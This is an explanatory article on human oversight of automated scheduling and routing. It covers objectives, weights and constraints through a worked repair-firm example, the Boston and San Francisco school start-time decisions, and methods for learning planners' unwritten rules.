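# Human oversight of automated scheduling and routing

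## How automated scheduling and routing works, and where people take part

Automated scheduling and routing means using software to decide which worker does which job, in what order, when and by what route. Warehouses, delivery fleets, hospitals, schools, airlines and public offices rely on it. A *planning system* is software that produces or changes schedules, work assignments or routes. A *planner* is a person who prepares, supervises or corrects schedules or routes, such as a dispatcher or a shift manager.

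The larger systems produce too many plans for people to read every one. *UPS Optimizes Delivery Routes* (Holland, Levis and colleagues, 2017) describes software that orders the day's stops for each of the parcel company's 55,000 American drivers. At the food-delivery company DoorDash, a planning system computes new courier assignments about every 20 seconds, according to *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning from Delayed Marketplace Feedback for Objective-Weight Adaptation* (Wu, Hou and Xie, 2026). An optimisation system now helps to plan the logistics of India's public food distribution, which reaches more than 810 million people according to INFORMS (2026), the professional association for operations research. People therefore exercise much of their control by setting the system's goals and limits, and by responding when a locked gate or an absent colleague disrupts a plan, rather than by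 reviewing each plan.

### What goes in and what comes out

A planning system needs a list of jobs with their locations, durations and deadlines, a list of people with their hours and skills, and a list of vehicles with what they can carry. It also needs rules and forecasts, especially forecasts of travel times and future work. The system uses these to produce a plan. In *LLM-Enabled UAV Dispatch*, a survey of drone fleets, Han, Quan and colleagues (2026) reduce the plan to who serves each task, when, where the vehicle moves and how the fleet divides limited resources.

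Any of these inputs can be wrong, and an error in one carries into the plan. UPS found that commercial maps weren't precise enough, so it bought one and corrected it with location records from its own vans and handheld devices. Preparing one route for the system, including map corrections, data checks and training, took an employee six days on average.

### Two technicians and four jobs

A repair firm has two technicians, Ines and Paul, and four jobs along one straight road. The depot stands between them.

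| Job | Travel time from the depot | Latest arrival |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 minutes west | 10:00 |
| B | 20 minutes west | 11:00 |
| C | 15 minutes east | 12:00 |
| D | 30 minutes east | 10:00 |

The road layout determines the other travel times. A to B takes 10 minutes, C to D takes 15, and A to C takes 25. Both technicians leave the depot at 9:00, every job lasts an hour, and the drive home does not count. D is a gas repair, and only Paul holds a gas licence.

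The *objective* is the quantity that the planning system tries to make as small or as large as possible. This firm wants little driving and little lateness, so its system looks for the plan with the lowest cost:

cost = minutes of travel + *w* × minutes late

The number *w* is a *weight* that sets how much one part of the objective counts relative to another. Two plans worth comparing differ only in the order of Paul's jobs.

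| Plan | Ines | Paul | Travel | Lateness | Cost if *w* = 0.2 | Cost if *w* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | A, then B | C, then D | 50 min | 30 min, at D | 56 | 80 |
| Punctual | A, then B | D, then C | 65 min | none | 65 | 65 |

The short plan scores better at a weight of 0.2, although the customer at D waits until 10:30, and the punctual plan scores better at a weight of 1. The two plans tie at 0.5, where fifteen extra minutes of driving balance thirty minutes of lateness. The right *w* depends on how the firm values fuel and working time against a customer's half-hour. Software can't compute that, so somebody has to choose *w*, even if only by keeping the supplier's default.

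The licence requirement is a *hard constraint*, a rule that no plan may break. If Ines and Paul swapped sides of the depot, travel would stay at 50 minutes, but Ines would be repairing gas pipes without a licence, so the system would discard that plan whatever the weight. The deadlines here are *soft constraints*, which a plan may break at a stated penalty in the objective. The firm decides whether each rule is hard or soft. If it made the 10:00 limit at D hard, the system would choose the punctual plan even at a weight of zero. But a hard constraint can leave the system with no valid plan, as the licence rule would on a day when Paul is ill.

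Objectives used in practice have the same form but more terms. Han and colleagues use a weighted sum of seven terms, including energy, delay, safety risk and loss of privacy. UPS treated customers' time windows as soft constraints and added penalties for left turns and for zigzagging across busy streets, because both make accidents more likely.

### Why nobody can check every plan

The four jobs can be put in 24 orders, and each order can be cut at one of five places, with Ines taking the jobs before the cut and Paul the rest. That makes 120 plans, and the licence rule removes half of them. Ten jobs and two technicians give 39,916,800 plans before any rule is applied. Twenty jobs and four technicians give about 4.3 × 10²¹, and a computer checking a billion plans a second would need more than 130,000 years to examine them all. Xiu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Vehicle Routing Problem Meets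 Large Language Models*, call this growth super-exponential, which means it is faster than even a tenfold increase with each added customer. The standard routing problem is also NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size.

But a planning system does not have to check every plan. In the example, someone must reach B, 20 minutes west, and someone must reach D, 30 minutes east, so every plan involves at least 50 minutes of travel. The short plan involves exactly 50, so no other plan can have less travel.

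The same kind of argument works on very large problems. The University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea* presents a 178-day route and a proof that no other order of stops would save even a second. The number of possible tours is roughly a 2 followed by 367,308 zeros. The researchers first solved an easier problem in which the traveller can split in half at a fork and take both branches. No real tour can be shorter than the solution to that problem. They then added restrictions that raised this lower limit until it equalled the length of the best tour they had. The proof covers the problem as stated, with estimated walking times and one walker who has no appointments.

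This imbalance limits what a human check can achieve. A planner can quickly see whether Paul holds the licence for D, but can't tell by looking at the plan whether any of the 10²¹ plans is better.

### Three kinds of planning system

An *optimiser* searches among plans under explicit rules. Exact methods, like the one behind the Korean tour, prove that no better plan exists, but their running time increases steeply as problems get larger and have more rules. Heuristic methods quickly build a reasonable plan without such a proof, then try changes, such as moving one stop or rebuilding part of a route, and keep those that improve the plan. UPS chose a heuristic method because its vans leave as soon as staff have loaded them, and one idle minute per driver per day would cost the company $15 million a year.

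A *learned model* is trained on earlier plans, expert solutions, or the outcomes of past decisions. It produces answers quickly because most of the computing happens during training. Xiu and colleagues find that such models are still weak at guaranteeing that a plan follows every rule, and at handling problem sizes and combinations of rules that were absent from the training data. Some learned models produce the assignment directly. *GenMatch* (2026) describes one for ride-hailing, and completed trips rose by 3.84% in tests on live traffic.

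More often, the learned model supplies one input to an optimiser, which makes the final decision. At the ride-hailing company DiDi, a model estimates the long-term value of matching a driver with a passenger, and a conventional optimiser then chooses the matches. In a two-week trial in five cities, drivers' income rose by 1.3%, though the smallest markets were flat or slightly down; *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) attributes the modest gain to the strength of the older system. DoorDash's model has an even narrower role. For each store, it picks a multiplier between 0.8 and 1.2 for the weight on fast delivery, much as if software adjusted *w* in the example, and the optimiser then assigns couriers within the constraints. In a two-week experiment across about 4,000 regions, the share of orders that couriers carried in batches rose by half a percentage point and courier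 time fell by 1.3 seconds per delivery, with no significant change in how long customers waited.

When a system combines a learned model with an optimiser, it can be hard to tell which one determined the plan. In *Machine Learning for Scheduling Decision Systems*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2025) suggest checking whether a later component can still restore or replace what the model chose. If so, the optimiser leads; otherwise, the model has fixed at least part of the plan. Their review of 101 studies found no like-for-like evidence for ranking either learning or optimisation above the other.

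A *language-model agent* starts from instructions in ordinary language, and the wording of its rules can cause problems. It can work out the plan in text, adding up times as a person would on paper, or it can write a program that passes the problem to an optimiser, run it and report the result. For the repair firm, the second approach would mean writing the cost formula and the licence rule as code. According to Xiu and colleagues, routes worked out in text are reasonable when there are few customers, but their quality quickly falls behind that of specialised methods as the number grows, and nothing guarantees that they obey the rules.

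### What language models can now do in planning

*PlanningBench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 467 written planning problems from six families: timetabling, allocation, shift rosters, routing and travel, production, and emergency response. Each problem contained all the facts it required, the models had no tools, and another language model marked the answers against a checklist. GPT-5.4, the best of the models tested, met 92% of the individual requirements but met all of them at once on only 63% of the problems. The rate of complete success matters more in a working operation, because a plan that includes even one unlicensed gas repair cannot be used. Small error rates compound, so a system that meets each requirement 92% of the time will meet six unrelated ones together about 61% of the time. On problems with fifteen or more requirements, GPT-5.4's rate of complete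 success was 40%. About two thirds of its failures were wrong calculations or assignments, and only 15% came from leaving a requirement out.

Agents that write and run their own solvers have done well on harder problems. *OR-License* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 31 problems from paid consulting projects and compared their solutions with those that clients had accepted from human experts. The agents received the original requirements and data and could question a simulated client. Grok 4.6 did best overall, with valid solutions 88% of the time that came within about 2% of the experts' quality. Several other models produced valid solutions less often, but those solutions were slightly better than the experts'.

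For nine of the eleven models, errors in stating the problem, such as missing rules or wrong objectives, were more common than faulty code. The agents asked between 87% and 98% of their questions before writing any solver code, and seldom went back to the client afterwards. An agent would misstate the problem if, for example, it took the 10:00 limit at D for a finishing time. Its optimiser would correctly report that nobody can finish there before 10:30, but it would have solved the wrong problem. Newer models have since replaced the ones in both tests, so success rates have probably risen, but an optimiser still cannot detect when its instructions misstate what the client wants.

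Companies also use language models to explain plans. Microsoft's system for planning shipments to its data centres pairs an optimiser with an assistant that answers planners' questions and tests alternatives for them. INFORMS's *2026 Edelman Gala Celebrates Excellence* (2026) credits the assistant with cutting the team's workload by 23%.

### The people, and the points at which they act

The people who set policy, including executives, engineers and regulators, decide what the system is for and what it may not do. At UPS, industrial engineers set a standing order in which drivers served the streets in each area, and it stayed in force for two years or more. Planners manage each day's operations. The local planner at a UPS centre decided how many vans went out and which territory each one covered. Workers carry out the plan, and UPS taught its drivers to use their judgment about when to depart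 from the standing order. The people the plan serves, such as customers, patients or pupils, seldom use the system themselves, but its deadlines affect them.

The first version of the UPS system failed because it ignored much of what these people knew and expected. The order of stops changed from day to day, parcels in the van were no longer in delivery order, and shops got their goods late in the afternoon, when the driver should have been collecting from them. Holland and colleagues recount that the company halted the tests and gave the team twelve months to prove the idea or drop it. The second version used a soft constraint to keep each customer near their usual place in the route. The first version had lacked, among other things, *private information*, meaning what planners or workers know that is not in the planning system's data, such as which streets to avoid when a school lets out.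 Planners in timber haulage spent one to two hours a day adjusting computed routes by hand to fit such unwritten rules, according to *Learning Implicit Feasibility Constraints for Real-World Routing and Scheduling* (2026).

Which component settles the details of a plan is a separate matter from who has the right to specify, release or stop it, and Liu and colleagues keep the two apart. An optimiser can fix every minute of the day and still leave the release of the plan to a planner; how much a firm lets the software do alone is a matter of degree. The repair firm's people can act at these points:

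| Point | Who acts | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the objective and its weights | Those who set policy | The manager sets *w* at 1 |
| Stating rules and correcting data | Those who set policy, planners, workers | The planner records that only Paul holds a gas licence |
| Setting the *authority limit*, the boundary within which the system may act without a person's approval | Those who set policy | The system may reorder a technician's jobs but may not cancel one |
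| Reviewing a plan before release | Planners | The planner looks over the two routes at 8:45 |
| Making an *override*, a person's change to, or refusal of, a decision that the system made or recommended | Planners, workers | Paul knows that the customer at D is out until 10:15, and goes to C first |
| Handling an *exception*, a situation that the system cannot resolve within its rules or that its makers did not foresee | Planners, workers | Paul's van breaks down, and the system hands the decision to the planner, which is an *escalation* |
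| Checking results over time | Those who set policy, planners | The manager compares late arrivals east and west of the depot |
| Complaining or asking for a correction | The people served | The customer at D asks why nobody came by 10:00 |
| Answering for the result | Those who set policy, and the firm itself | The firm explains the delay and makes it good |

Review before release is a weaker safeguard than its place in the table suggests. Reviewers have difficulty judging whether a better plan exists, and they are also subject to *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The points where people take part also differ in how much they affect. Paul changes only one morning when he reverses his two jobs, while the manager's change of *w* from 0.2 to 1 applies to every route the system computes from then on.

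## Setting the objective: deciding what counts as a good plan

Setting the objective is a question of policy. The repair firm can't determine the weight *w* on lateness from its data, because the firm pays for the driving while the customer does the waiting. Two managers who agree on every fact can still choose different weights, and the software will find the best plan for whichever weight it is given.

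Converting everything into money does not solve this problem. If late arrivals lead to refunds and lost contracts, the firm can estimate what a late minute costs it and derive *w* from that, but it has then decided to count only its own money and leave out the customer's unpaid morning off work. The same difficulty arose in Boston in 2017, when the school district planned to hold down its bus costs by moving elementary classes earlier. The district's savings did not include what families would have to pay for after-school care. Parents objected that earlier dismissals would shift that cost to them, according to *Boston Public Schools Reverses Decision to Change Start Times* (2017), by the city's public broadcaster, GBH.

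### Weights as exchange rates

In the repair firm's formula, *w* is the number of extra minutes of driving that the firm will accept to spare a customer one minute of lateness. The short and punctual plans tie at *w* = 0.5 because the punctual plan adds half a minute of driving for each minute of lateness it avoids. The optimiser chooses the punctual plan at any higher weight.

| *w* | Most driving the firm will add to avoid 30 minutes of lateness | Plan chosen |
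|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6 min | Short |
| 0.4 | 12 min | Short |
| 0.6 | 18 min | Punctual |
| 1 | 30 min | Punctual |

If the vans average 40 kilometres an hour, a weight of 1 means that the firm will drive about 670 metres to spare a customer one minute, and a weight of 0.2 means about 130 metres. A manager can discuss these distances with a colleague or a customer more easily than a weight of 0.2. The table also shows that plans change in jumps. Doubling *w* from 0.2 to 0.4 does not change this morning's routes, but raising it to 0.6 sends Paul to the other end of the road.

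The effect of a weight depends on the units of the quantity it multiplies. *Let's Have a Conversation* (Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin, 2026) gives the example of a school principal who asks a language model for a timetable for ten schools. The principal wants to limit both the largest number of students who start at the same time, which keeps bus costs down, and the average change from current start times, with "twice the weight" on the number of students. The first quantity is measured in students and the second in minutes, and no school in the example can move by more than 100 minutes. In raw units, then, taking 51 students off the busiest start time would outweigh any possible reduction in disruption, and the second aim would hardly matter. Somebody has to put the two quantities on a common scale first, and the choice of scale can change the timetable.

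### Choosing from plans instead of choosing weights

Some plans can be ruled out before anyone discusses values. If Ines went to B before A, the firm's total driving time would rise by ten minutes and its customers' total waiting time by thirty, so no sensible weight favours that plan. A plan is *Pareto-efficient* when no other plan improves on it in one aim without doing worse in another, and the set of all such plans is the *Pareto frontier*. Of the 60 plans that respect the gas licence, only the short plan and the punctual plan are on the frontier. The other 58 can be ruled out by arithmetic, but a person has to choose between these two.

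Asking for a weight and letting the optimiser choose the plan can hide a good compromise. Suppose a neighbouring firm could lend a licensed technician who is 25 minutes from D and free at 9:47. Paul would then do only C. Total travel would be 60 minutes, and the customer at D would wait until 10:12.

| Plan | Travel | Lateness |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 50 min | 30 min |
| Borrowed technician | 60 min | 12 min |
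| Punctual | 65 min | none |

All three plans are Pareto-efficient, but the borrowed-technician plan beats the short plan only if *w* is above 0.56, and beats the punctual plan only if *w* is below 0.42. No weight satisfies both conditions, so an optimiser that minimises the weighted sum will never return this plan. A manager who saw the table might well pick it, reasoning that customers will forgive a delay of twelve minutes but not thirty.

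People also find it hard to say what they want before they have seen what is possible. *Optimization Meets Participation*, by Jeloudar, Lo and Mentzer, describes work with San Francisco's school district on new zones for elementary school admissions. Participants struggled to list their requirements at the start, partly because many depended on local details such as hills and highways, and conflicts between goals often became clear only when participants saw a map. The researchers therefore alternate between drawing feasible maps and letting participants revise their demands, until they have a collection of good maps that shows the trade-offs. Maps with six large zones reduced the number of high-poverty schools in simulations, while maps with 18 small zones did not reduce segregation but tended to keep children closer to home. The district's survey on school closures instead had parents divide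 12 imaginary coins among baskets with labels such as "equity", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Those answers don't show how much longer a bus ride a parent would accept.

Comparing actual plans sometimes shows that goals thought to conflict can be improved together. Gillani (2025), in *A community-driven optimization framework for redrawing school attendance boundaries*, found boundaries that improved both socioeconomic integration and transport efficiency, with stable transitions between schools. This can happen when the current plan is far from the point where improving one goal means worsening another.

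Drossman and colleagues measured how much back-and-forth conversation helps people get the timetable they want. They had language models play parents, principals and officials, each with a hidden formula for scoring timetables, and ran nearly 3,500 conversations between them and software agents that could propose schedules. The simulated stakeholders reached their best timetable 65% of the time through conversation and 17% of the time in a single exchange, even when they tried to state everything at once. Because each formula was fixed from the start, the experiment shows that conversation helps convey preferences, but not how real people form them or how a group with different preferences comes to agree.

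As the number of aims grows, more plans fall on the Pareto frontier, because one plan is less likely to match or beat another on every aim. Somebody then has to choose which few dozen to show, and that person has considerable influence over the result.

### Boston, 2017

School start times affect transport costs because a bus can serve several schools if they open at different times. Finding a good arrangement is hard enough that many districts improvise. In *From School Buses to Start Times*, Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin (2019) describe the results as expensive, inequitable and sometimes bad for students' health. The three researchers, then at MIT, won a contest to design Boston's bus routes and went on to compute start times for the whole district. Boston wanted later starts for teenagers, who need the sleep, and earlier dismissals for young children, so they would be home before dark.

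By those measures the plan was a large improvement. The MIT team and school officials report in *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies* that the plan would have cut the share of high school students who start before 8:00 a.m. from 74% to 6%, cut the share of elementary students who leave after 4:00 p.m. from 33% to 15%, and saved $12 million a year.

The School Committee approved the policy on 6 December 2017, and the district published the list of times the next night. Seventeen schools would open at least two hours earlier and five at least two hours later, according to WBUR's *After BPS Reschedules School Start Times By Computer, Parents Push Back* (2017). At Mendell Elementary School, the day would start at 7:15 instead of 9:30 and end at 1:55 instead of 4:10. More than 8,000 people signed a petition. On 22 December the superintendent, Tommy Chang,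 withdrew the plan, writing that the shifts had "caused a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended".

The district had consulted families. Mission Hill Gazette's *BPS will not implement new start times after blowback from parents, community* (2018) reports the district's count of 18 months of outreach and 17 meetings, and a survey drew more than 10,000 responses. But the questions were abstract. Patrick Banfield, a Mendell father, told the Gazette that other parents remembered only general questions, such as whether they would favour an earlier start. Parents at a school that opens at 9:30 might easily say yes to that without imagining 7:15. The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019), an essay by the law professor Ellen Goodman, says the consultations hadn't shown families how their own children's days would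 change, or let them experiment with the model. Ito's *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI* recounts that the *Boston Globe* published a simulation in which readers could adjust the priorities, but only after the district had dropped the plan.

Boston kept the new bus routing plan, which eliminated about 50 routes and saved an estimated $3 million to $5 million a year. The public tolerated this plan but rebelled against the new school start times, though the same team's software produced both. Ito, an MIT professor who first backed the protesters and later came to think the new start times were better than the old ones, believes that the use of an algorithm added to the anger. The public's tolerance of the routing plan suggests that it wasn't the main cause.

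### San Francisco, 2021

A 2019 California law required high schools to start no earlier than 8:30 and middle schools no earlier than 8:00 by July 2022. Delarue and Martin got a second chance in December 2020, when San Francisco's school district asked them for help. *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision* (Delarue, Lian and Martin, 2025) describes the project. In an earlier abstract under the same title, Zhen Lian calls the problem a chicken-and-egg dilemma. Officials know the aims and local constraints but can't compute a schedule, and the researchers who can compute one don't know what would make it acceptable. Each group has to wait for the other, and they have to repeat the process whenever someone changes their mind.

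The three researchers built a simple mathematical model of two such teams. According to UVA Darden, Delarue's business school at the University of Virginia, they concluded that making the teams less dependent on each other helps more than making either one faster. In practice, that meant giving officials a tool they could operate themselves. The Boston software had needed 30 minutes to compute a schedule. For San Francisco, the researchers used a much rougher estimate of bus costs, which cut the time to tens of seconds. They deliberately gave up some precision because the aim was a schedule "good enough" to protect the bus budget. They then generated a few thousand schedules and put them behind a Google spreadsheet, where officials ticked the constraints they cared about and saw the best remaining options.

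Officials in the San Francisco Unified School District (SFUSD) chose three start times, 7:50, 8:40 and 9:30, to replace the 18 or 19 that schools had used before the pandemic. The 50-minute gaps allow one bus to serve three schools. They also chose a schedule in which many neighbouring elementary schools finish at the same time, so that teachers can train together. An optimiser with only bus data would not have been set up to seek that. The district forecast savings of about $3 million a year when it announced the times in May 2021; the researchers later put the figure at nearly $5.5 million. All three start times still appear in SFUSD's *School Start and End Times for 2025-26*.

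*New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (INFORMS, 2025) reports that a majority of the nearly 28,000 elementary school families and staff surveyed a year later approved of the changes. *Surprise?* (Patel, 2023), a student poster from Georgia Tech, counts 6,304 responses, so the larger number may be the people invited. Average satisfaction on Patel's five-point scale was 3.26, slightly better than neutral. Parents who got their first choice of start time averaged 4.09, those who got their second choice 2.73, and those who got their third 1.84.

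### Does participation explain the difference?

Drossman and colleagues, one of whom worked on both projects, write that Boston's attempt failed because stakeholders felt excluded, whereas San Francisco's tools let principals, parents, administrators and transport coordinators explore the options. Their explanation is only partly convincing.

Boston consulted the public extensively beforehand. UVA Darden and INFORMS describe the users of San Francisco's tool as policymakers and district leaders. Eight months after the change took effect there, SFUSD (2022) announced a survey inviting elementary and K–8 families to compare the three times. Parents were unhappy in San Francisco too. ABC7 News reported that many "sounded off" about the new times at a school board meeting in May 2021.

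The two plans also differed greatly in how much they disturbed. SFUSD (2021) lists the changes for 127 schools, which allows a comparison.

| | Boston | San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| Schools that kept their start time | 20 of 125 (16%) | 48 of 127 (38%) |
| Median change | 1 hour | 15 to 30 minutes |
| Largest changes | 22 schools by two hours or more | 15 schools by an hour or more |
| Notice given | Nine months | Twelve weeks |
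| State law requiring later starts | No | Yes |

Even excluding schools whose start times did not change, San Francisco's median change was 40 to 50 minutes. The MIT team and Boston officials themselves wrote that the change in Boston was too large for the district to absorb. Goodman also acknowledges that many families might have rejected the plan however well the district explained it, and notes that the team could have rerun the software with more weight on stability, which would have made the plan somewhat less equitable.

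San Francisco had other advantages: the law required the change, and the pandemic had kept its schools off their old timetables for more than a year. The pandemic can't be the whole explanation, though. Chalkbeat's *District posts new start times for schools across Philadelphia* reports that Philadelphia took its new list of times offline within days of posting it that summer, after complaints from parents, principals and teachers. Rough Draft Atlanta's *Atlanta Public Schools changes high school start time after outcry from students* (2021) reports that Atlanta dropped a 7:45 start for high schools after a petition. Neither city is a clean comparison, because both planned to have teenagers start school earlier, against the medical advice.

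Patel's figures, like the size of the changes, indicate that people were judging the result. Every family in San Francisco went through the same process, but satisfaction was more than two points lower among those who got their third choice than among those who got their first.

Comparing two cities isn't enough to separate all these causes, but the most plausible account is that participation mattered because it changed the plan. Officials who could see thousands of complete schedules before committing to one had the chance to find a schedule that moved fewer schools by smaller amounts, a chance nobody had at Boston's 17 meetings.

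### Who should own the objective, and how often to review it

The objective should belong to whoever has the authority to impose its burdens and will have to defend them. In a school district that is the elected or appointed board, and in the repair firm it is the manager. On the day of Boston's withdrawal, the *Boston Globe* ran an op-ed that Ito helped to edit, headlined "Don't blame the algorithm for doing what Boston school officials asked". But the School Committee had voted a day before the public saw the times, which made it easy to approve the aims without considering how they would affect Mendell. An owner should approve the weights together with at least one full plan that those weights produce. For the repair firm, "*w* = 1" should be presented to the manager as "we will drive up to half an hour more to avoid a half-hour delay", which is a decision a manager can defend.

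Engineers and suppliers have a narrower job. They choose the scales and the shortcuts in the computation, and they should explain plainly to the manager responsible for the weights how each one affects the plan. If a firm keeps the supplier's default weights, the manager is still responsible for them and should know how much of one goal they trade for another.

The people affected by a plan need to see their own result while it can still change, and they need a way to object afterwards. Boston's website suggested after-school programmes, letters to employers and transfers to other schools, but WBUR noted that these options did not include recomputing a single school's time. Goodman proposes a tool that would show how one such change affects everyone else, which would at least provide reasons for a refusal.

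How often to review the objective depends on how much people arrange their lives around the plan. One Boston mother had picked her children's school for its late start, because their father worked nights and saw them in the morning. A district that re-optimised every year would keep disrupting such arrangements. San Francisco surveyed families near the end of the first year and said the answers would inform any changes from 2024–25, three years after the launch. The repair firm can review *w* every few months, because its customers don't plan their lives around its schedule. At DoorDash, software adjusts the weight on fast delivery for each store, so people review the permitted range of 0.8 to 1.2. A new law, a jump in fuel prices or a run of similar complaints justifies an earlier review.

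### When a measure replaces the aim

Planning systems work with quantities that are easy to count, which often stand in for something else. Boston counted elementary students who left school after 4:00 because it wanted children home before dark. A 1:55 dismissal adds no students to that count, but it leaves working parents to find childcare for the afternoon. Ito notes that the team could have added constraints against such extreme cases. The plan's measure of equity had a similar weakness. About 10% of white elementary students started before 8:00, compared with 31% of Black and 27% of Latino students, according to Chang's figures in GBH's *Parents Demand District Ditch Early Classes for Elementary Students* (2017). Under the plan, just under half of every group would have started that early, so the gap would have closed by making early starts more common for everyone.

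Totals and averages can also hide how a burden is shared. The repair firm's formula counts one customer's 30-minute wait the same as 30 customers' one-minute waits. If it squared each customer's wait in minutes, the long wait would score 900 and the thirty short ones 30 in total, so the optimiser would give much higher priority to avoiding long delays. Neither formula is the correct one, so the firm has to decide which reflects its priorities.

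A proxy can also fail through carelessness. Boston's separate system for assigning children to schools was supposed to offer each family high-quality schools nearby. For sixth grade, its designers had it judge quality by the nearest top-rated kindergarten schools. Many of those schools had no sixth grade, and Northeastern University's *Here's what happened when Boston tried to assign students good schools* reports that many communities ended up with no top-rated option. Average travel distance did fall, according to Boston Magazine's *An Algorithm "Diminished Integration" at Boston Schools, a Report Found*, so anyone who looked only at that number would have thought the system had succeeded.

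Rough measures are still useful for searching if someone checks the finished plans against a better measure. Jeloudar and colleagues search for zones using quick statistics such as the balance of students and seats, then simulate which schools families would choose within each zone and judge the maps by the results. An easier check is to look at the most extreme cases in a plan before publishing it. Boston had promised exceptions for schools with many medically fragile students, then moved the start time of the Henderson School, which teaches such children alongside their classmates, from 8:30 to 7:15. Sorting the list of schools once by size of change and once by number of medically fragile students would probably have brought both Mendell and Henderson to someone's attention.

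## Turning rules and unwritten knowledge into limits

Once a firm has settled its objective, somebody has to specify which plans the planning system may not choose. The rules come from laws, contracts and planners' memories, and have to be turned into conditions the software can compute. For example, "Only licensed staff repair gas pipes" becomes a table of licences and a condition on every assignment. Writing the condition raises questions the rule left open, such as whether a licence that expires at noon covers a job that starts at 11:30. The programmer answers these questions if nobody else does. The firm also has to choose a penalty for breaking each soft constraint, and the size of the penalty determines how readily the system will break it.

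### A penalty that is too low

Suppose the repair firm promises to do every job on the agreed day and makes this promise a soft constraint. Each job the system postpones adds a penalty of 25, the same as 25 minutes of driving. Postponing D, the distant gas repair, cuts travel to 35 minutes and removes all lateness.

| *w* | Lowest cost with all four jobs | Cost without D | What the system does |
|---|---|---|---|
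| 0.2 | 56 | 35 + 25 = 60 | All four jobs |
| 1 | 65 | 35 + 25 = 60 | Postpones D |

At the lower weight, the system keeps the promise. If the manager then raises *w* to 1 because customers complain about late arrivals, the system stops going to D, even though the promise and its penalty haven't changed. The customer there used to wait half an hour and now gets no visit, while the day's figures show perfect punctuality.

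A penalty enforces a rule only if it is larger than the most that breaking the rule could save. On this morning, the most it could save is 21 at a weight of 0.2 and 30 at a weight of 1, and a job two hours away would make it far larger. So anyone who changes a weight needs to check the penalties again.

A penalty of 10,000 would stop the system from postponing a job it could fit in. But if several rules carry penalties of that size, the system treats breaking any of them as equally bad. The firm can avoid this by ranking its rules. The optimiser first finds the fewest possible breaches of the most important rule, holds that number fixed, and then considers the next rule.

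### When no plan satisfies every rule

If the promise is a hard constraint and Paul is ill, there is no valid plan. Many optimisers can then list a smallest set of conflicting conditions. Here they would be that D must happen today, that D needs a gas licence, and that nobody at work holds one. Changing any of the three would resolve the conflict, but the list doesn't show which change would be best.

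The firm can't waive the licence requirement, because it is a legal duty. It can hire a licensed technician for the day or postpone D. With the promise treated as a soft limit and a penalty of 200 for breaking it, the system would postpone D without anyone's approval. Ines would do A, B and C, reaching C at 11:55, five minutes before its limit.

Whoever has the authority to make a promise should also decide, preferably in advance, when the firm may break it. In the timber-haulage model in *Learning Implicit Feasibility Constraints for Real-World Routing and Scheduling*, opening hours, the number of loading machines and the limit on each truck's trips are hard constraints, while a mill's order for wood is soft. In a week with too few trucks, some mills therefore get less wood than they ordered, and no driver gets extra trips. Managers who use such a model should know that its constraints determine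 which promises the firm breaks.

### Reading rules from past routes

Drivers and planners also follow rules that nobody has written down. In 2021 Amazon ran a routing contest with support from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It used records of 6,112 delivery routes from five American metropolitan areas. Contestants had to predict the order the driver had chosen for each route's stops, and a lower score meant a closer match.

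In *Data-driven Vehicle Routing in Last Mile Delivery*, Arslan and Abay (2021) report a score of 0.0795 for minimising travel time alone. They noticed that a driver's next stop was in the same small delivery zone 85.2% of the time, so they multiplied the travel time by 10 for a move to a closely related zone and by 100 for a move to any other. A five-minute drive to a closely related zone therefore counted as 50 minutes. They gave these adjusted times to an ordinary route optimiser. On 1,107 good-quality routes the score was 0.0367, and the method took third place. The rule is short enough for a depot manager to read and dispute.

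### CLIF

CLIF, short for Constraint Learning for Implicit Feasibility, is the system that the timber-haulage researchers built to learn such rules automatically. Their industrial partner in Canada has about 110 trucks, 50 mills and more than 900 forest sites. The method has three steps:

1. An optimiser computes the cheapest plan for each of 192 past weeks, and the researchers pair it with a version adjusted to the planners' unwritten rules.
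2. Three predictors learn from these pairs. For every possible truck journey, such as one from a given site to a given mill on Tuesday morning, each estimates the probability that the journey belongs in the adjusted plan. The system uses whichever estimate is furthest from one half.
3. The optimiser plans again with an extra term in its objective:

cost = transport cost + λ × total disagreement with the predictions

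The disagreement for one journey is the difference between the decision (1 if the plan includes the journey, 0 if not) and the predicted probability. If the probability is 5%, including the journey adds 0.95λ to the objective and leaving it out adds 0.05λ. At λ = 200, about the value the researchers settled on, including it adds 180 more than leaving it out. The optimiser will still include the journey if doing so lowers the rest of the objective by more than 180. A learned rule in CLIF is therefore a soft constraint, and λ, the *penalty coefficient*, sets the size of the penalty for breaking it.

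In tests on 20 later weeks, CLIF's plans always obeyed all five rules under study. They cost at most 1.7% more than plans from an optimiser that had the rules written into it. The researchers point out that perfect compliance doesn't prove the predictions are good, because a large enough λ forces compliance with any predictor better than chance. The low extra cost is better evidence, since a poor predictor would also have ruled out useful journeys.

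The training data are the weak point because the firm's planners did not always log their changes, and the plans that trucks followed mixed lasting rules with reactions to road closures and breakdowns. So the researchers asked the planners which rules they applied most often, chose five, and had software generate the adjusted plans. One rule bars deliveries to certain mills after a set hour. The planners confirmed that the results looked realistic.

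So far, CLIF has recovered only rules that people had already stated. A rule that a planner can state is better written directly as a constraint, which is exact and easier to inspect. CLIF would be most useful for rules that nobody has put into words, but the researchers have not yet tested it on those. It is also unknown how much CLIF would reduce the hour or two that planners spend on manual changes each day, because the researchers give no figure for the time spent with CLIF in use, and a pilot was still in preparation.

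### Capping the distance from the driver's usual tour

In *Integrating driver behavior into last-mile delivery routing*, Dieter, Caron and Schryen of Paderborn University in Germany train a neural network on 5,112 tours from the Amazon records to predict the order in which a driver would visit a set of customers. An optimiser then looks for a better tour, judged by travel time and penalties for arriving outside customers' time windows. A hard constraint limits how far the suggested tour may depart from the predicted one, on a scale from 0 (the same order) to 1. Exchanging the first two and last two customers on a tour of seven gives a distance of about 0.30.

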